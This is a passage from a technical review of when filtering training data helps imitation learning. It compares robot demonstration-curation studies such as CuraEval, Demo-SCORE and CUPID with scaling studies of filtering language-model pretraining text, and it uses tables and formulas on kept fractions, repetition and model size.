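On the nut task, training on all 300 demonstrations gave a success rate of 79.7 per cent. The table shows the results for fewer demonstrations. Its last three columns are in percentage points and are calculated from unrounded rates.

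| Kept fraction p | Kept number n | Random subset | Best filtered set | Effect of size | Effect of selection | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 225 | 76.3% | 82.4% | −3.4 | +6.2 | +2.8 |
| 0.5 | 150 | 70.7% | 77.6% | −9.0 | +6.9 | −2.1 |
| 0.25 | 75 | 62.5% | 66.0% | −17.2 | +3.5 | −13.7 |

The loss in performance from having fewer demonstrations grows steeply as the set shrinks, while the gain from selecting better ones stays small. Filtering therefore has little net effect on performance when at least half the pool is kept, but clearly lowers it when only a quarter is kept.

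By interpolation between the random subsets, the best 150 demonstrations did as well as about 250 random ones, so each was worth about 1.7 random demonstrations. Each of the best 75 was worth about 1.3, and each of the best 225 about 1.7 if the curve for random subsets continues in the same way beyond 300. For filtering to match training on all the demonstrations, each one kept has to be worth 1/p random ones, which is 1.3 at p = 0.75, 2 at p = 0.5 and 4 at p = 0.25.

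The table makes filtering look somewhat better than it is, because it shows only the best result from seven or nine selection rules at each size. A laboratory that chose in advance to keep the shortest demonstrations would have seen net effects of +0.8, −3.2 and −16.7 points.

After correction for multiple comparisons, three filtered sets were significantly better than a random subset of the same size, but none was significantly better than the full pool. A useful gain over the full pool is still possible, since the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.9 to +6.4 points for the best set at p = 0.75.

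The smallest set, the 75 shortest demonstrations, gave 63.0 per cent, about the same as a random 75, even though 60 of them were by the most skilled operators and only three by the least skilled. Part of the reason may be that short demonstrations contain less data. These 75 averaged 159 time steps, against 269 for the whole pool, so they held about 40 per cent fewer steps than a typical random set of 75. They may also have covered fewer situations.

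### What the scores measure

One of the selection rules in *CuraEval* comes from *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning*. It splits the path of the robot's hand into frequencies and adds up the power at all of them, and it prefers demonstrations with a low total. This looks like a measure of smoothness. But by Parseval's theorem, a standard result about such sums, the total is

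W = T × Σ‖x(t)‖²,

where T is the number of time steps and x(t) is the hand's position at step t. Playing the same positions in a random order would leave W unchanged, so it cannot distinguish a smooth movement from a jerky one. The average of ‖x(t)‖² varies by only about 4 per cent between demonstrations of the same task, which makes W nearly proportional to T². The rule therefore ranks demonstrations by duration. On the nut task, its ranking had a correlation of 0.999 with duration, and at p = 0.5 the two rules kept exactly the same 150 demonstrations.

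At p = 0.25, however, this rule gave 66.0 per cent success and duration gave 63.0. The rankings are so similar that most of this difference is probably noise, and it is nearly as large as the whole selection gain in the table's last row.

A badly chosen score can lower the success rate more than the loss of data does. One rule favoured demonstrations that added variety to the set of paths. At p = 0.25, it kept 51 demonstrations by the least skilled operators and two by the most skilled, and the success rate fell to 41.7 per cent. Three random subsets of the same size gave between 59.8 and 62.5 per cent. On the can task, the same rule gave 74.0 per cent, compared with 94.7 per cent for a random subset.

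Operator skill alone doesn't explain these results. Two other rules based on variety each kept 16 demonstrations by the most skilled operators, 24 by the middle group and 35 by the least skilled, yet one gave 47.0 per cent success and the other 58.0 per cent.

### How the test was run

*CuraEval* also shows that an apparent gain from filtering can depend on how the models are tested. At first, the experimenters tested each model at several points during training, with 50 episodes each time, and reported the highest success rate. By this measure, keeping the shortest 75 per cent of the nut demonstrations raised success from 76.7 to 86.7 per cent. They then tested only the final version of each model, with 200 episodes and a different set of starting positions. For the same three training runs, success was 80.5 per cent with all the data and 79.5 per cent with the filtered set. With a recurrent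 network, a gain of 6.7 points under the first method became a loss of 1.0 point under the second.

Reporting the highest of several noisy results tends to overstate the true success rate. With 50 episodes and a true success rate of 80 per cent, the standard error is 5.7 points, so the best of many tests can easily be ten points too high. This inflates the full pool's result too, but not necessarily by the same amount. The experimenters changed three things at once, so nobody can tell which one caused the reversal.

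### Pools that contain failures

Even the worst demonstrations in *CuraEval* succeeded, but *Quality over Quantity* (Lee, Min and colleagues, 2026) deliberately included failures in the pool. Its method ranks demonstrations by how closely their effects on the model's parameters match those of a few trusted demonstrations.

The pool for a simulated can task held 100 successful and 100 failed demonstrations. The method kept 100 demonstrations, and 99.4 per cent of their time steps came from successful ones. A model trained on them succeeded 99.2 per cent of the time, compared with 76.0 per cent for the best competing filter.

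In a test where a real robot arm had to grasp a banana, the pool contained 60 successful demonstrations and 40 failed ones. The method kept 60 demonstrations, including some failures. Successful attempts made up 83.6 per cent of the time steps it kept, up from 58.7 per cent in the full pool. This was enough for a success rate of 86.7 per cent, 30 percentage points above the best competing filter.

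These pools suit filtering well. When Lee and colleagues knew what share of the demonstrations had succeeded, they kept about that share, which is the best fraction to keep when the score records only success or failure. The possible gain from filtering was 50 percentage points for the can and 40 for the banana. The possible gain in *CuraEval*'s pools was zero by the same score.

The trusted demonstrations can also come from the robot itself. Lee and colleagues first trained a model on 100 successful and 50 failed demonstrations of a cabinet-opening task, then ran it 20 times, and it succeeded five times. They scored each demonstration higher if it resembled the five successes and lower if it resembled the 15 failures. Training on the top 100 demonstrations gave a higher success rate than training on all 150.

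Filtering can help even if no demonstration is bad. In another test, the robot had to pick up and place a banana, but the 80 available demonstrations used a peach, a mango, a snack and a packet of gum. Training on the 40 most relevant ones gave 93.3 per cent success, well above training on all 80. The filter selected for relevance to the banana, so a demonstration it discarded might have been good for its own object.

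### Pools that contain unreliable methods

A method that works for the demonstrator may fail when a robot copies it. *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (Chen, Lessing and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of lifting a spoon by the edge of its bowl. A person can do this, but a robot that copies the motion slightly inaccurately drops the spoon.

Their method, Demo-SCORE, finds such demonstrations in four steps:

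1. Train a policy on the whole pool.
2. Run it at several stages of training and record which episodes succeed.
3. Train a small classifier to tell the situations in successful episodes from those in failed ones.
4. Discard every demonstration whose situations the classifier rates, on average, as less promising than those in the test runs.

The threshold in the last step determines p, so the designer doesn't choose p. In simulated tests on the nut task, Chen and colleagues mixed one skilled person's demonstrations with scripted ones that gripped the nut differently. All the demonstrations succeeded.

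| Human | Scripted | Discarded | Kept | Kept fraction p | Success after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 104 | 96 | 0.48 | 91.8% |
| 100 | 100, from two scripts | 93 | 107 | 0.54 | 93.8% |
| 200 | 20 | 35 | 185 | 0.84 | 96.1% |
| 200 | 100 | 142 | 158 | 0.53 | 93.4% |
| 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 0.50 | 94.5% |
| 200 | 400 | 400 | 200 | 0.33 | 96.5% |

Average success was 94.4 per cent with filtering and 79.9 per cent without. In four of the six mixtures, the filter discarded about as many demonstrations as were scripted (within seven), which suggests that it removed mainly the scripted ones.

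A simple calculation shows why filtering helps so much. Suppose a clone uses each method as often as it appears in the pool. If a share b of the demonstrations use a method that works with probability s, and the rest use one that works with probability g, the clone succeeds with probability (1 − b)g + bs. Removing the weaker method raises success by b(g − s), minus any loss from having less data. Scripted demonstrations made up 43 per cent of the average mixture. If g is 94.4 per cent, the unfiltered result implies that s is about 61 per cent.

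Keeping fewer demonstrations lowered performance only slightly here. The two mixtures that kept about 100 demonstrations averaged 92.8 per cent, and the two that kept exactly 200 averaged 95.5. The effect of size was larger in *CuraEval*, where going from 75 to 150 random demonstrations of the same task added 8.2 points, and going from 150 to 300 added another 9.0. Demonstrations by a single skilled person are more consistent than those by six people, so a model probably needs fewer of them.

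Chen and colleagues report the best result from any stage of training, a practice that at first produced misleading results in *CuraEval*. But with 256 test episodes, the standard error at 94 per cent is only 1.5 points, so choosing the best result is unlikely to account for a gain of 14.5 points.

Filtering raised success rates by 15 to 40 percentage points on four tasks with a real two-armed robot, where the pools held 40 to 120 demonstrations. A fifth task, filling a cup with jelly beans, had 124 crowdsourced demonstrations and 100 by experts. The policy trained on all of them never completed the task, while the policy trained on the filtered set completed it 20 per cent of the time.

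Demo-SCORE also needs information from outside the pool, namely test runs of a trained policy. The main simulations used up to 400 runs, although training the classifier on ten per stage still gave 92.0 per cent.

### When the best-looking demonstrations are the wrong ones

*CUPID* also uses a trained policy's successes and failures in test runs to estimate how much each demonstration raised or lowered its success rate, then keeps the most helpful demonstrations. Two of its tests on a real robot show how ranking demonstrations by apparent quality can fail.

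In the first experiment, the robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf. In 80 demonstrations the operator slid the bin, and in 40 the operator first lifted it into position. Before testing, the experimenters shifted the weight inside the bin so that sliding no longer worked. A policy trained on all the demonstrations always slid the bin and failed. Filters that favour smooth, predictable movement gave low scores to the lifting demonstrations, and policies trained on their selections kept sliding the bin. *CUPID* traced the failures to the sliding demonstrations, and success rose to between 84 and 88 per cent.

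In the second experiment, the robot had to take a book off a shelf, pulling it upwards if another book lay on top. Most demonstrations with a white background showed a horizontal pull, and the policy learned to associate that background with that motion. It succeeded 44 per cent of the time with all the data and 84 per cent after filtering. The discarded demonstrations were competent, but there were too many of them for the policy to learn the right cue.

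*CUPID* also tested rankings based on the operators' true skill. In simulation, discarding demonstrations from the least skilled operators first steadily raised the average quality of the data, but Diffusion Policy's success rate fell on two of three tasks. Filtering can therefore hurt performance even when skill is measured perfectly.

The third task, in which two arms move an object between them, gave the opposite result. A policy trained on fewer than 100 of the 300 demonstrations, chosen by a ranking that combined influence and quality, outperformed the standard version trained on all of them. Random selection does badly on this task. In *CuraEval*, training on 75 randomly chosen demonstrations cut the success rate from 33.5 to 16.5 per cent, though those models were still improving when training stopped.

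Estimates of influence are noisy. When *CuraEval* repeated the procedure with three separately trained policies on the nut task, the rankings correlated with each other at only 0.16 to 0.31. Selecting demonstrations by the average of the three worked about as well as selecting them by duration, but took 36 hours of GPU time before the final training.

### Logs of reinforcement learning

Filtering helps most on data that no person produced. *Quantile Filtered Imitation Learning* reports results for cloning the best episodes from logs of simulated walking robots. Scores run from 0 for random movement to 100 for an expert. Each cell gives the score for cloning all episodes, then the score for cloning only the best.

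| Robot | One half-trained agent | An agent's whole training history | Half-trained agent and expert mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 41.9 → 42.3 | 34.3 → 37.8 | 61.1 → 92.0 |
| Walker | 68.6 → 73.7 | 26.2 → 61.8 | 78.5 → 108.8 |
| Hopper | 49.9 → 57.5 | 23.2 → 77.0 | 49.1 → 110.1 |

Filtering helps more when the log is more varied. Episodes by a single agent are much alike, and filtering them added at most eight points. A training history includes the agent's earliest and worst attempts, and removing the weaker episodes more than doubled the score for two of the three robots. In the mixed logs, filtering can separate the episodes of two agents with very different abilities, much as Demo-SCORE separated two ways of gripping a nut.

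The experimenters tried keeping several different fractions of the demonstrations and reported the best result, which slightly favours filtering but can't account for a gain of 54 points. Long logs are also easy to generate with simulated agents, so even a small fraction can contain plenty of data.

In a maze task, cloning the best episodes scored 57.3 and cloning all episodes scored 60.3, a difference within the noise. Filtering single actions by their estimated value scored 91.0 on the same data. A failed episode can still contain many good moves, and a filter that discards whole episodes loses them. Filtering by action scored higher in seven of the table's nine cells, but it lacks the limit on divergence that selecting whole episodes provides.

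### Pools with little to remove

Robot datasets often contain few bad episodes when people collect them for practical use rather than to test a filter. The data for the four real tasks in *Real World Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realistic Data Source* are an example. On all four tasks, cloning the full dataset scored slightly higher than cloning only the best episodes.

The pools held between 609 and 1,000 episodes from a carefully designed script. On the sliding task, the average episode scored 0.82 and the best 0.93, so perfect selection could have raised the average by at most 0.11. The clone of the full dataset scored 0.68, which is 0.14 below the average episode it imitated. For lifting, selection could have added at most 0.05, and the clone scored 0.13 below its data. On both tasks, the robot lost more from imperfect imitation than it could have gained from better examples. These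 figures are rough because each model was tested on only 12 episodes.

*Curriculum Offline Imitation Learning* (2021) had already named this conflict the quantity–quality dilemma. It also appears outside robotics. In the language-model experiment described earlier, from *Filter, Then Reweight*, discarding a fifth of the attempts worked better than discarding two fifths.

### Why the results differ

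The nut task allows a close comparison because *CuraEval* and Chen and colleagues both trained Diffusion Policy on it. Without filtering, their average success rates were almost identical, at 79.7 and 79.9 per cent. The filtered sets were also similar in size, with 150 demonstrations at p = 0.5 in *CuraEval* and 96 to 200 in Demo-SCORE. Yet success after filtering was at most 77.6 per cent in *CuraEval*, while it rose to 94.4 per cent in Demo-SCORE. Neither the difficulty of the task nor the number of demonstrations kept can explain so large a difference.

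The most likely explanation is that the filters removed different kinds of demonstrations. The slower operators in *CuraEval* did roughly what the faster ones did, only less efficiently, so their demonstrations were still useful, though less so than the fast ones. The scripts in Chen and colleagues' pools trained the model to use a different, less reliable grip. Demonstrations of an unreliable method can make a model worse, so removing them can improve it even though less training data remains.

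The harm from discarding demonstrations also depends on pool size. Removing half of 300 varied demonstrations lowered performance on the nut task by nine points. Removing half of a very large log may do almost no harm, so a modest gain in quality would be enough to make filtering worthwhile. Carey's results fit this, since filtering to 1 per cent helped only in the largest pool, but they are too confounded to be more than weak evidence.

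The effect of task difficulty is less clear. On the can task, *CuraEval*'s success rate was 96.7 per cent with all the data and 94.7 with a random quarter, so filtering could not raise or lower it much. Keeping the shortest half gave 99.3 per cent, which was not a significant improvement. *CUPID* suggests that filtering helps most on difficult tasks that need precision, where poor demonstrations do more harm. But a shortage of data also does more harm on difficult tasks. Both effects appear on the two-armed task, where removing demonstrations at random lowered the success rate a lot and selecting them well raised it.

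Before filtering demonstrations, researchers can examine the model's failures to judge whether filtering will help. If some demonstrations teach the behavior that causes the failures, such as gripping a spoon by its edge, removing them is likely to help. Filtering will probably worsen performance if the model fails in situations that few demonstrations cover.

The fractions that worked are also much larger than those in discussions of quantilizers. Demo-SCORE kept 33 to 84 per cent of the nut demonstrations, which uses 1.1 to 0.17 nats of the divergence budget. Lee and colleagues kept 50 to 67 per cent. At these fractions, exact selection can at most triple the expected amount of any harm. Among the studies of human demonstrations, only Carey's study reports a clear gain at p = 0.01, where the expected harm could rise a hundredfold.

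None of the robot studies measured rare harms. They measured success rates or average scores over at most a few hundred episodes per model, and sometimes only 12, which is far too few to show whether filtering made a one-in-a-thousand accident more common.

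## Scaling studies of data filtering

Language models also learn by imitation, by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in text that people wrote. Developers usually score this text and discard most of it before training. Web text is plentiful enough for researchers to vary the fraction kept, the model size and the length of training over wide ranges, which would be very expensive with robot demonstrations. They have found that strict filters work best for small models and short training runs, and that the best cut-off loosens as the model or the run grows. A small filtered set has to be repeated to fill a long run, and the model learns less from each repetition.

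### The value of repeated data

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured what repetition is worth in about 400 training runs, with models of up to 9 billion parameters. They fitted a formula for the effective data D′, the number of fresh tokens that would teach a model as much as the repeated ones:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)).

Here U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and R* is a constant that they estimate at about 15. For small R, the formula gives roughly U(1 + R), so repeated tokens count almost as much as new ones. In their largest comparison, four passes over 44 billion tokens led to a loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen) only 0.5 per cent higher than one pass over 178 billion. For large R, the effective data levels off at about 16U, and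 further passes add almost nothing.

The table below uses the formula to estimate roughly when filtering helps, for a filter that keeps the top tenth of a pool. Effective data is in multiples of the pool's size. In each row, the filtered set and the whole pool get the same amount of training. The last column shows how many random tokens each kept token must be worth for the filtered set to match the whole pool.

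| Passes over the whole pool | Passes over the top tenth | Effective data, whole pool | Effective data, top tenth | Value needed per kept token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 40 | 3.72 | 1.49 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 7.77 | 1.60 | 4.9 |
| 40 | 400 | 14.89 | 1.60 | 9.3 |

In a short run, the kept tokens need to be only slightly better than average. In a very long run, the model learns nearly all it can from either set, and the requirement approaches 1/p, or 10. Robot policies usually train for many passes over a small dataset, which is why 1/p was the break-even value in the experiments on the nut task.

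These figures are only illustrative. Muennighoff and colleagues fitted the formula to sets of equal quality, and it does not describe runs in which heavy repetition makes a model worse. In their direct tests of filtering, keeping the quarter of the text that a model trained on Wikipedia predicted best, and repeating it almost twice, improved the average score on 19 language tasks, but removing documents with overlapping passages did not. They advised reserving filtering for noisy datasets.

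### Longer training favours looser filters

Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, were the first to combine differences in quality with the declining value of repetition in one law. They trained CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, on a pool of 128 million image–caption pairs from the web. Their starting point is a standard learning curve,

y = a × n^b + d,

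where y is the model's error and n is the number of samples it has seen so far, counting repeats. (Elsewhere n is the kept number.) The constant d is the error that remains however long training lasts, and a sets the scale. The exponent b is negative, and the further it is below zero, the more useful the data. Goyal and colleagues estimate it at −0.18 for the best tenth of the pool and −0.10 for pairs ranked between the top 30 and the top 40 per cent.

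Repetition moves the exponent towards zero. After k passes, its value for the next pass is

b × (1/2)^(k/τ),

where τ is the half-life, the number of passes after which the data are half as useful. Writing b_j for the exponent on pass j and n_j for the samples seen by the end of it, the error after k passes is

y = a × n_1^(b_1) × (n_2/n_1)^(b_2) × … × (n_k/n_(k−1))^(b_k) + d.

Suppose the best tenth has a half-life of four passes. By the fifth pass, its exponent is −0.09. That pass increases the number of samples seen by a quarter, which cuts the reducible error, the part above d, by 2.0 per cent. Fresh pairs of the same quality would have cut it by 3.9 per cent, and fresh pairs from the weaker group by 2.2 per cent. The model would therefore learn slightly more from fresh pairs in the weaker group than from a fifth pass over the best ones. The curves that Goyal and colleagues fitted to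 their experiments cross at a similar point.

They predict the effect of a looser filter by averaging the exponents of the groups it keeps and multiplying the half-life by the number of groups. A filter that keeps the top 20 per cent combines two groups, each a tenth of the data, so its data start out less useful than the best tenth alone but keep their value for twice as many passes.

Their best-known comparison uses the filter behind LAION, a public image dataset. The filter keeps about a tenth of the pool. When training covered 128 million samples, or ten passes over the filtered set, filtering raised average accuracy on 18 tasks by 7.5 percentage points. Beyond 450 million samples, training on the unfiltered pool gave better results. By then, training had used each pair in the filtered set about 35 times, compared with three or four times for each pair in the full pool.

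This reversal shows only that one fixed cut-off had become too strict. With a different quality score, the best subset under the fitted law was the top 10 per cent for runs of up to 100 million samples, the top 20 per cent for runs of 100 to 350 million, and the top 30 per cent for longer runs. These switching points may not apply to other models, because CLIP learns by comparing samples with one another, so the number of possible comparisons grows with the square of the dataset's size. Goyal and colleagues also note that the reversal could come much later in a larger pool.

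### Ten passes over a tenth of the text

Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) reported a result more favourable to strict filtering in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*. They compared RefinedWeb, a moderately filtered collection of web text, with DCLM-Baseline, the tenth of RefinedWeb's documents that a quality classifier scores highest. Models made either one pass over RefinedWeb or up to ten passes over a tenth as much text from DCLM-Baseline, so the total amount of training was the same.

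The outcome depended on weight decay, which pulls a model's parameters towards zero during training and so discourages it from memorising examples. The table shows average scores on 22 tasks for models with 12.6 billion parameters, each trained on 252 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline, including repeats.

| Passes | Usual weight decay | Doubled | Tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.547 | 0.546 |
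| 2 | 0.541 | 0.546 | 0.545 |
| 5 | 0.532 | 0.539 | 0.528 |
| 10 | 0.489 | 0.523 | 0.513 |

With the usual weight decay, training for ten passes instead of one lowered the score by 0.061. Doubling the weight decay recovered more than half of that drop. With this change, ten passes over the filtered set beat one pass over the tenfold larger set at several compute budgets.

A robot laboratory could repeat the mistake shown in the table's first column by choosing its training settings on the full pool of demonstrations and reusing them for the much smaller set it keeps. The model may then memorise those few demonstrations, which would make filtering look worse than it would with settings tuned for the smaller set.

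Fang and colleagues expect the result to reverse when data are much scarcer than compute. A developer with enough compute for ten passes over RefinedWeb would have to make a hundred passes over DCLM-Baseline to use it all.

### Training on unfiltered text

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, asked which dataset gives the best model when compute is not a constraint. Their main pool was a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and they compared it with five filtered versions.

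| Filter | What it keeps | Kept fraction | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Documents with at least two very common English words | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Repetition | Documents with few repeated lines or phrases | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English | Documents that a classifier identifies as English | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb | Documents that pass these three filters and similar ones | 13% | 87 million |
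| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb without duplicates, filtered again for quality | 2.1% | 14 million |

They trained models of different sizes on each set for many different lengths of time, tuned the weight decay, and measured the average loss on three collections of cleaner text. Given enough training, models with at least 330 million parameters did better when trained on the unfiltered pool than on any filtered set. The best result came from a model with a billion parameters trained on the whole pool. A model with 15 million parameters did better with every filter except the strictest than with the unfiltered pool, and more training seemed unlikely to change that.

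Fourteen million tokens is a tiny dataset, so Mohri and colleagues tested whether the strictest filter had lost only because the pool was small. They repeated the comparison with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline, more than the RefinedWeb pool had, and the unfiltered pool still came out ahead for large models with enough training.

They also deliberately added junk documents to the pool. In one test, the junk was extra web documents with their words shuffled. After about 11 billion tokens of training, the 330-million-parameter model did better with the shuffled documents than without them, except when the shuffled documents outnumbered the original pool eight to one. Shuffled text still shows which words tend to occur together, such as "France" and "Paris". Documents made of random letters contain no such information, but they did less and less harm as the models grew.

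A simple example shows why the benefit of filtering depends on model size. Suppose the data contain k tasks whose inputs never overlap, and a linear model can store r independent patterns. If r is at least k, the model learns every task as well as it could have learned each one alone. If r is smaller, the model can't learn every task, and it may learn an unwanted one in place of a wanted one. Filtering out unwanted tasks can therefore help only when the model is too small to learn them all.

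In the same experiments, a billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered text overtook one trained on RefinedWeb after about one pass over the 670-million-token pool, three passes over 2 billion tokens and ten over 10 billion. Larger models needed fewer passes. Extrapolating these trends, Mohri and colleagues estimate that the full crawl of 240 trillion tokens would beat RefinedWeb at about 10^30 operations, roughly 2,000 times the compute they give for the largest recent training runs.

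They obtained this figure in two ways, first by assuming 600 training tokens per parameter and then by assuming four passes over the data. The agreement gives the figure only limited support because the two assumptions imply very different training runs. Under their rule of six operations per parameter per token, the first implies a model with about 17 trillion parameters trained for about 42 passes, while the second implies about 170 trillion parameters. The full crawl is also 24,000 times larger than the largest pool they tested. RefinedWeb keeps 13 per cent of the text, so the forecast does not cover stricter filters.

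### Data per parameter

The seemingly contradictory results of Fang and colleagues and of Mohri and colleagues come from models with very different amounts of data for their size. Fang and colleagues' largest model had 12.6 billion parameters and was trained for ten passes over about 25 billion filtered tokens, or about two unique tokens per parameter. Mohri and colleagues' billion-parameter model had only 87 million RefinedWeb tokens, or 0.09 per parameter.

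The table below orders the comparisons by this ratio, assuming that RefinedWeb keeps 13 per cent of each pool. In the row for Fang and colleagues, the filtered set is DCLM-Baseline and the larger set is RefinedWeb.

| Study | Parameters | Different filtered tokens per parameter | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohri and colleagues, pool of 670 million | 1 billion | 0.09 | Larger set ahead after about 1 pass |
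| Mohri and colleagues, pool of 2 billion | 1 billion | 0.26 | Larger set ahead after about 3 passes |
| Mohri and colleagues, pool of 670 million | 80 million | 1.1 | Larger set ahead eventually |
| Mohri and colleagues, pool of 10 billion | 1 billion | 1.3 | Larger set ahead after about 10 passes |
| Fang and colleagues | 12.6 billion | 2.0 | Filtered set ahead of 1 pass over the larger set |
| Mohri and colleagues, pool of 670 million | 15 million | 5.8 | Filtered set stays ahead |
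| Mohri and colleagues, pool of 10 billion | 80 million | 16 | Filtered set stays ahead |

When the filtered set is small relative to the model, the model soon learns all it can from it, and even one pass over the larger set works better. Filtering works better when the filtered set is large relative to the model, because the model can store only so much and better text makes better use of that capacity. Between these extremes, the outcome depends on how many passes the developer can make over the larger set. The two studies use different filters and tests, so the exact ratios matter less than the order.

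Robot policies are probably near the top of this table. The 300 nut demonstrations in *CuraEval* contain about 81,000 time steps, while the networks that learn from such data have millions of parameters. The thresholds do not carry over directly, because a time step includes images and continuous movement and isn't equivalent to a token. But the comparison fits the result on that task, where keeping only a quarter of the demonstrations clearly lowered the success rate.

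### Tests on high-quality text

A strict filter can disappoint even when no text is repeated. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) gave every model enough text to train without repetition, so that only quality varied. They studied the usual type of filter, a classifier that learns to tell a small trusted collection from ordinary web text. The filter keeps the fraction p of web documents that look most like the trusted ones. The result is a selected distribution, with web text in place of human behaviour.

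For most trusted collections, stricter filtering kept raising accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. However, the models' loss on the trusted text first fell and then rose as p shrank for all but one of the collections. For two collections, models trained with the strictest filters predicted the trusted text worse than models trained with no filter.

The classifier's ranking explains this. A well-trained classifier orders documents by the ratio

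(probability in the trusted collection)/(probability in ordinary web text).

A document scores highly if it is typical of the trusted collection and unusual on the web. Trusted documents that resemble ordinary web pages score poorly, and a strict filter removes the web pages most like them. Nait Saada and colleagues divided one trusted collection into tenths by score. Stricter filtering steadily improved the model's predictions of text in the top tenth and sharply worsened its predictions of text in the bottom tenth.

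A laboratory that trained a classifier to tell expert demonstrations from ordinary ones would face the same problem. If experts differ from other demonstrators mainly in flicking the cloth, the top-scoring demonstrations would contain more flicking than the experts' own. Movements that everyone makes, including experts, such as smoothing a sleeve, would have little effect on the ranking.

Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that filtering is mainly useful for removing bad data, not for isolating a tiny set of excellent documents. They recommend using a small high-quality collection to score a larger pool instead of training on the small collection alone.

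Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, include repetition, and their study is the closest of these to the problem of choosing p. They compared the top 1, 5, 10 and 20 per cent of a web collection, mixed each with unfiltered text, and tested the models on the high-quality data used to train the quality classifier. The top 5 per cent gave the best results until about 5 billion tokens of training, after which the top 10 per cent did better. At 30 billion tokens, the loss was 2.33 with the top 10 per cent and 2.80 with the top 1 per cent.

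A model's loss on a test set is the entropy of the test data plus the KL divergence of the data from the model. The entropy is the same for both models, so the difference of 0.47 nats per token is entirely due to divergence. The looser filter brought the model closer to the high-quality text than the stricter one did. The top 1 per cent contained only 26 million tokens, so even if these made up just a tenth of a 30-billion-token run, the model would see each one about 115 times.

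The same may be true of demonstrations. When the top 1% of a pool contains very few recordings, a clone of the top 10% could approximate the top 1% better than a clone of those few recordings.

Across more than 2,000 training runs, Sedova and colleagues found that mixing unfiltered text with scarce data made repeating the scarce data less harmful. Models could see the scarce data 15 to 20 times before more repetition stopped helping. The usual rule of thumb is about four times, but it comes from repeating an entire dataset. Larger models began to overfit sooner but still reached a lower loss.

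### When a very small set is best

A few results suggest the opposite. In *Hard Way, The Only Way* (2026), Dohmatob analyses a linear classifier with far more examples than input dimensions. If the labels are correct and the selection is ideal, the best training set contains only the hardest examples, twice as many as there are dimensions. With 40 dimensions, the best set has 80 examples, whether the pool contains ten thousand or a million.

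When the classifier is trained with a squared-error loss on the whole pool, its error falls in proportion to one over the square root of the pool's size. Training on only the hardest examples makes the error fall in proportion to one over the pool's size, so a pool 100 times larger cuts the error by a factor of 100 instead of 10. This pattern resembles the simple model of normally distributed scores, in which a laboratory with more recordings should use most of them to select more strictly.

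Ideal selection, however, requires knowing where the true boundary between the classes is, because the hardest examples are those closest to it. When data are scarce and the selector is misaligned, Dohmatob finds that keeping all the examples is best. If the selector is excellent, it is best to keep an intermediate fraction of the easiest examples.

Dohmatob and colleagues use their related theory to explain why very small datasets can work for fine-tuning, which is further training of a model already trained on a large amount of text. The s1 project selected 1,000 worked solutions to mathematics problems from a pool of 59,000. A model fine-tuned on the selection scored 56.7 per cent on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and one fine-tuned on the whole pool scored 53.3 per cent, a difference of one problem out of 30.

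This still means 98 per cent of the pool added nothing measurable. On the hardest AIME problems, though, scores rose from 28.4 per cent for models fine-tuned on 1,000 examples to 35.4 per cent with 2,000 and 52.1 per cent with 10,000. Dohmatob and colleagues suggest that the original model could already solve most ordinary problems and needed only refinement, while the hardest ones required skills it lacked. By the same reasoning, a few dozen excellent demonstrations might be enough for a robot model that can already fold most clothes, but not for one that has never handled cloth.

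### Cut-offs in recent models

Strict filters leave too little text for the largest training runs. DCLM-Baseline contains about 3.8 trillion tokens, between 1 and 2 per cent of the crawl it came from. Mohri and colleagues point out that, under the usual guidelines, this is too little to train a trillion-parameter model, even if some of the text is repeated.

Some developers now use a graded cut-off, including several copies of the best documents, fewer of the next best and none of the worst. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open language model, calls this quality-aware upsampling and reports that it beat a single cut-off at every level of repetition tested. The Olmo developers use it to choose documents within each source and use a separate method to balance topics.

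Fang and colleagues' experiments suggest that grading helps most when good text is scarce. When they chose 138 billion tokens from a pool of 3.8 trillion, one copy of each of the best documents worked about as well as a graded scheme (average scores of 46.1 and 46.0). When they chose the same amount from a pool of only 280 billion, the graded scheme scored 41.2 and two schemes with a fixed number of copies scored 40.4.

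In *InfoLaw* (2026), Liu, Zhou and colleagues develop a scaling law for choosing such mixtures. They divide web text into six groups by quality and assume that each group contains a limited amount of information, which the model learns at a declining rate as the text repeats. In one experiment, a model trained on the top 5 per cent about 16 times initially learned as fast as one trained on it about ten times, but later improved more slowly and finished with a higher loss.

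For a model with 2.5 billion parameters, the recommended mixture under the law takes 50 per cent of the training text from the top 5 per cent of the pool, 49 per cent from the next 15 per cent and 1 per cent from the 20 per cent after that. Training passes over the best group ten times and the next group about 3.3 times. This mixture gave a lower loss than the four others Liu and colleagues tried.

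The selection guarantee can cover such a mixture. No document in it is more than ten times as common as in the pool, so an exact copy of the mixture would have the same cost limit as a hard cut-off at p = 0.1. The mixture has a lower KL divergence, 1.7 nats instead of 2.3, and its training set contains about twice as many different documents. But its selection gain is smaller, because the hard cut-off has the highest average score of any distribution with that limit, as Taylor proved. A laboratory with few demonstrations might accept the smaller gain to get the larger training set.

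### From web text to demonstrations

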